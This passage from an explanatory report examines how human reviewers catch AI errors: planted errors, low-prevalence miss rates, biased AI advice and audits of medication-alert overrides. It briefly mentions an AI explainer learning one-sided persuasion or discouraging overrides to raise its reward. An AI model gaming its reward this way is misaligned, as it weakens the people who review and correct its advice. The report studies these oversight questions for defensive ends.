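An error weight of about 1.5 would cancel the reward for one-sidedness on those sentences. The explainer might then learn to find the quotation that exposes a mistake, or it might learn only to offer a quotation for each side. The second outcome might not help people, since those in the debate group, who saw both sides, did no better than people with no help.

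The people receiving the advice would also change during training. A reward based on decisions from the second wave of the fact-checking study would have favoured evidence over no help, but by the third wave evidence no longer made a detectable difference. A developer who trains on the split between right and wrong advice would therefore have to keep collecting new decisions from people, including some who work without the AI.

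## Planted errors and audited overrides in working systems

Airport security officers who watch X-ray images clear nearly every bag, because nearly every bag is harmless, so a year of ordinary work gives little evidence of whether an officer would spot a bomb. Airports therefore create test cases in which the officer should not clear the bag. They use threat image projection, software that inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. When the officer reports the weapon, the software immediately reveals that the image was planted. Regulators in many countries require the system (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

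An airport security officer has no AI adviser, but the job is structured like reviewing one. The default recommendation is that each bag is safe, which is almost always right, and an officer who stops a bag overrides it. When the airport plants a weapon, it knows the default is wrong, so it can give officers feedback and score each one's detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how airports use these scores to require remedial training for operators whose monthly performance falls below a set standard.

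A monthly score for one person is noisy, though. If the pass mark is 60%, an officer who spots 70% of false weapons on average and is tested on 20 a month will fail about one month in nine by chance.

### People miss more errors when errors are rare

Planted weapons may also help officers find real ones, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's group repeated the test in 2007 with realistic X-ray images of baggage, and the miss rate rose from 20% when half the bags held a target to 46% when 2% did.

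Trained staff show the same pattern. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) gave screeners five sets of bags. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, banned objects were scarce in every set except the fourth. The screeners were better at finding them in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when the objects were scarce again.

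Most of the effect comes from a change in how much evidence people demand. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1% to 30% of trials had a target with one in which about half did. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was 1.8 standard deviations higher, a very large shift. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change detectably. The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

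The direction of the shift is hardly in doubt, but the 1.8 is probably too high, because the smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data, and few of the experiments went below 1%.

### Moving the threshold back

Reviewers trained on AI advice that contains many errors learn a low threshold for overriding it, and an explainer trained on their decisions is fitted to that same threshold. Reviewers then have to raise their threshold when the AI is right nine times in ten.

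The size of the problem can be calculated for an idealised reviewer. Suppose wrong advice looks more suspicious than right advice by two standard deviations on average, with bell-shaped distributions. The reviewer learns the suspicion threshold that gives the most correct decisions at the AI error rate seen in training, then applies it to 1,000 cases, 100 of which the AI gets wrong.

| Error rate in training | Errors caught | Right advice rejected | Correct decisions out of 1,000 | Balanced score |
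|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 841 | 84% |
| 25% | 67% | 6% | 913 | 81% |
| 10% | 46% | 2% | 930 | 72% |

The three reviewers are equally good at telling right advice from wrong, but the one trained on an even mix makes 89 fewer correct decisions than the one trained at the natural rate.

The same table makes the tendency to miss rare targets look less like a failing, because a reviewer who wants the most correct decisions should miss more than half the errors when errors are this scarce. If following wrong advice is worse than rejecting right advice, the best threshold is lower. When it is three times as bad (a cost ratio of 3), the 25% row is the best of the three. In general, the odds of right to wrong advice in the training set should equal the natural odds divided by the cost ratio. Here that is 9 divided by 3, or three right cases for every wrong one. Training on a balanced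 set teaches the best threshold only if the cost ratio equals the natural odds, which is also when the threshold formula for the error weight gives the balanced score.

Reviewers who misjudge the new error rate will not make this adjustment by reasoning. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of base-rate neglect, the habit of ignoring how common something is. A mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those with a positive result do, but doctors often estimate close to 80%. If they had trained on mammograms from a group in which half the women had cancer, 89% of positive results would have meant cancer, so their training would have confirmed the mistake.

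### How long a trained threshold lasts

The best evidence on duration comes from a phone app for labelling medical images. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) analysed the answers of 803 people who judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They judged the images in blocks of 80, and either 20% or 50% of the images in each block were melanomas. The app marked every answer right or wrong in some blocks and gave no feedback in others. People could complete up to four blocks a day for six days.

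A block with feedback changed people's threshold in the next block. After a block with few melanomas, people demanded more evidence before calling a lesion cancerous, and after a block with many they demanded less. The shifts were small to moderate, between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. Blocks without feedback had little or no effect on the next. The shift was as large in the second half of the next block as in the first, and the delay between blocks, which could run to days, made no significant difference. The shift also appeared when the next block gave feedback, so feedback on 80 answers at the new melanoma rate did not erase it.

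A threshold learned from frequent errors could therefore last through a reviewer's first days on the job. Wolfe's data stop at six days and at 20% melanomas, so they don't show what happens over months of work with an AI that is wrong once in a hundred cases.

Accurate feedback after each case seems to be the main thing that corrects a threshold. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, thresholds moved about one standard deviation further when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, although the confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.9. Summaries at the end of a block had no detectable effect, but all the evidence on summaries comes from a single publication. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which teaches people to expect nothing. Giving reviewers practice with feedback at the natural error rate would therefore raise their threshold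 to the right level for raw accuracy, and they would start missing errors again.

Ordinary work gives lopsided feedback. Wolfe notes that officers who stop a bag quickly find out whether they were right, because someone opens it, while a missed weapon probably goes unreported. Likewise, a loan officer may hear from a colleague within the hour about overriding good advice, but hear nothing for a year about approving a bad loan. This pushes the reviewer's threshold towards following the AI, whatever they learned in training.

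Researchers have tried to hold the threshold down in other ways:

- **Money.** *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards improved people's detection of rare targets, but how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than its reward when the two conflicted. A bonus for correct overrides may then offset only part of the effect of rarity.
- **False feedback.** Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment that marked some correct "no target" answers as misses, which improved detection. In a mammography task, exaggerated reports of misses made people too ready to report cancer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* adds motivation to the list of things that help. An employer could hardly lie to its staff about their errors for long, however.
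- **Bursts of frequent targets.** Of seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried in the 2000s, including pairing searchers and slowing their responses, only this one raised detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The bursts came with feedback, and they also raised false alarms, as one would expect if they mainly lowered the threshold.

### Planted errors have to resemble real ones

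Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets work better than a lower threshold. Participants searched for a letter T among L shapes, and 10% of the ordinary trials contained one. In one condition, the researchers scattered 50 extra trials among the 250 ordinary ones. Each extra trial contained a T, and a red circle marked its location after the participant answered. The extra trials raised the share of trials with a T from 10% to 25%.

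People then found more of the ordinary targets, with no detectable rise in false alarms. But false alarms were under 2.2% in every condition, because a T among L shapes is unmistakable once seen. Suspicious-looking loan files are more ambiguous, so reviewers who detected more problems in them would probably also raise more false alarms.

In the next experiment, 160 people searched for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied which one they planted. People got better at finding the planted letter, but when every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding an O, and vice versa. An eye-tracking experiment with 32 people suggested why. Planted targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. People looked first at items that resembled the letter planted most often, but they inspected no more items before giving up.

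A fourth experiment suggested that planted targets help mainly by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. If so, a warning that 5% of cases are planted might provide some of the benefit, at least until reviewers learned to recognise the planted cases.

Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some projected weapons look unrealistic, because of image artefacts or because nobody would pack a bag that way, and that this could make the system less effective. An officer could score well by noticing the artefacts, without getting better at finding real weapons. An AI developer who plants errors runs the same risk, since the critics trained on inserted bugs specialised in much the same way.

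*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting catch trials (known cases) in the workload did not improve cancer detection over the simpler procedure of having two people read each image.

### Experts checking an AI's ratings

The closest test of planted errors in AI advice comes from education. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) introduces a system of three AI agents that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts first scored 12 videos on ten qualities without help. For each item, they then saw the AI's score and reasons, rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and could revise their own score.

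The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors. After removing errors that an expert could not have checked from the video, they had 26 planted errors to compare with 80 scores that the AI got about right.

Experts' agreement ratings averaged 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct scores. The ROC AUC for detecting errors was 0.77, meaning that a planted error drew less agreement than a correct score 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. They caught 51% of the planted scores that were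 too high and 40% of those that were too low.

As with the flaw warning in the thousand-case example, the value of those objections depends on how often the AI is wrong. About one in four of the 106 items was wrong, and the experts' objections were right slightly more often than not. If they objected to wrong and right scores at the same rates with an AI that was wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, they would object to 44 wrong scores and 90 right ones. Overriding the AI on every objection would lower accuracy from 90% to at most 85.4%. Doing so would be worthwhile only if following a wrong score did more than about 2.05 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

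Experts gave their own scores before seeing the AI's and seldom changed them afterwards. They revised 21% of their ratings on planted errors and 17% on correct items. Keeping the first score was often the right response to a planted error, though Dong and colleagues take the low revision rates as a sign that people can notice a problem without acting on it. Of the revisions on planted errors, only 17% moved towards the wrong score. The low revision rate is more worrying on correct items, where experts may have ignored good advice, although many of their first scores presumably needed no change.

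Assistance did seem to help on items without planted errors, where the experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. One researcher who had read the AI's comments set the reference scores, and no group rescored the videos without the AI, so practice or the choice of reference may explain part of the gain. With reference scores that did not use the AI's comments, the gain shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

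Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that outside testers have planted failures to check the automated monitors at leading AI companies, but that no comparable test of the people who review AI agents' work behind those monitors has been run or publicly shared.

### Errors that lean one way

Reviewers learn from the direction of the errors they see as well as from their number. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, both before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. Each person worked with two AIs. One was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. About nine in ten of the other's training cases were dengue, so it diagnosed dengue far too often. Participants saw 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each AI, so both were equally accurate on the cases participants saw.

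| | Balanced AI | Dengue-heavy AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice (relative AI reliance) | 55% | 12% |
| Right first answers kept after wrong advice (relative self-reliance) | 58% | 75% |

Both differences were statistically significant. von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the second AI's bias and stopped relying on it. If so, they did so indiscriminately. They gave up 25% of their right answers after wrong advice from the dengue-heavy AI, twice the rate at which they accepted its corrections.

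Another possible explanation is that the instructions described dengue as "very rare", with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe, yet the researchers drew the patients from a data set in which dengue was as common as a cold. A participant who believed the instructions would have rejected most dengue diagnoses, including the correct ones. People who train on artificial cases to review AI output face the same conflict between what they know about the world and what the training set contains.

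The dengue-heavy AI also changed people's own judgement. Its advice doubled the odds of choosing dengue over a cold, relative to the effect of the balanced AI's advice. Over the 60 cases, participants increasingly answered "dengue" before seeing the AI's diagnosis. Base-rate neglect and the AI's bias seem to have reinforced each other. This shift complicates any measure that uses the first answer as a baseline, because the baseline moves towards the AI's answers. It is also a reason to plant errors in both directions, as Dong and colleagues did with inflated and harsh scores.

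### Medication alerts, the mirror case

When a doctor in a hospital orders a drug, the prescribing software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or an excessive dose. Doctors override most of these alerts, often with good reason. For example, the patient may have taken the same combination of drugs safely for years.

When most alerts are wrong, the neutral error weight falls below 1. If only one alert in ten deserves action, p is 0.1 and the neutral weight is 1/9, so a correct decision on a right alert should count nine times as much as one on a wrong alert. Rewarding an explainer for raw accuracy would teach it to help doctors dismiss alerts, just as it teaches an explainer to persuade people to agree when the adviser is usually right.

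To find out whether doctors dismiss the right alerts, a hospital can audit the overrides. Reviewers read the patient's record afterwards and judge, against written criteria, whether each override was appropriate. The result is easily misread. Suppose a hospital logs 1,000 alerts with these outcomes:

| | Alert deserved action | Alert did not deserve action |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed the alert | 60 | 40 |
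| Doctor overrode the alert | 100 | 800 |

In an audit of the 900 overrides, 89% were appropriate. But doctors overrode 100 of the 160 alerts that mattered, so a is only 37.5%, while b is 95%. The hospital can calculate a and b only by also auditing the alerts that doctors followed.

Audits also take a lot of staff time. If two reviewers each spend ten minutes on 200 records, the work takes about 67 hours, and any disagreement needs a third opinion. Reviewing 100 overrides and 100 accepted alerts takes no longer than reviewing 200 overrides, and it allows the hospital to estimate a and b. Planted errors avoid the need for reviewers' judgement, but a hospital could not safely plant dangerous orders in live prescribing without a reliable way to intercept them.

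Scoring whether an override was appropriate differs from scoring its outcome. A doctor who overrides a drug-interaction warning and orders extra blood tests may have acted sensibly even if the patient later bleeds, and a careless override usually does no harm. Knowing the outcome may influence reviewers, so it should be hidden from them until they have decided. Their verdict then comes close to Guo and colleagues' rational standard, which judges a decision by what the person could have known.

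An explainer rewarded for the share of overrides that auditors approve would have an incentive to discourage all but the most obvious overrides. If doctors overrode only 100 clearly irrelevant alerts, auditors would approve 100% of those overrides, but the doctors would be acting on 740 alerts that deserved no action.
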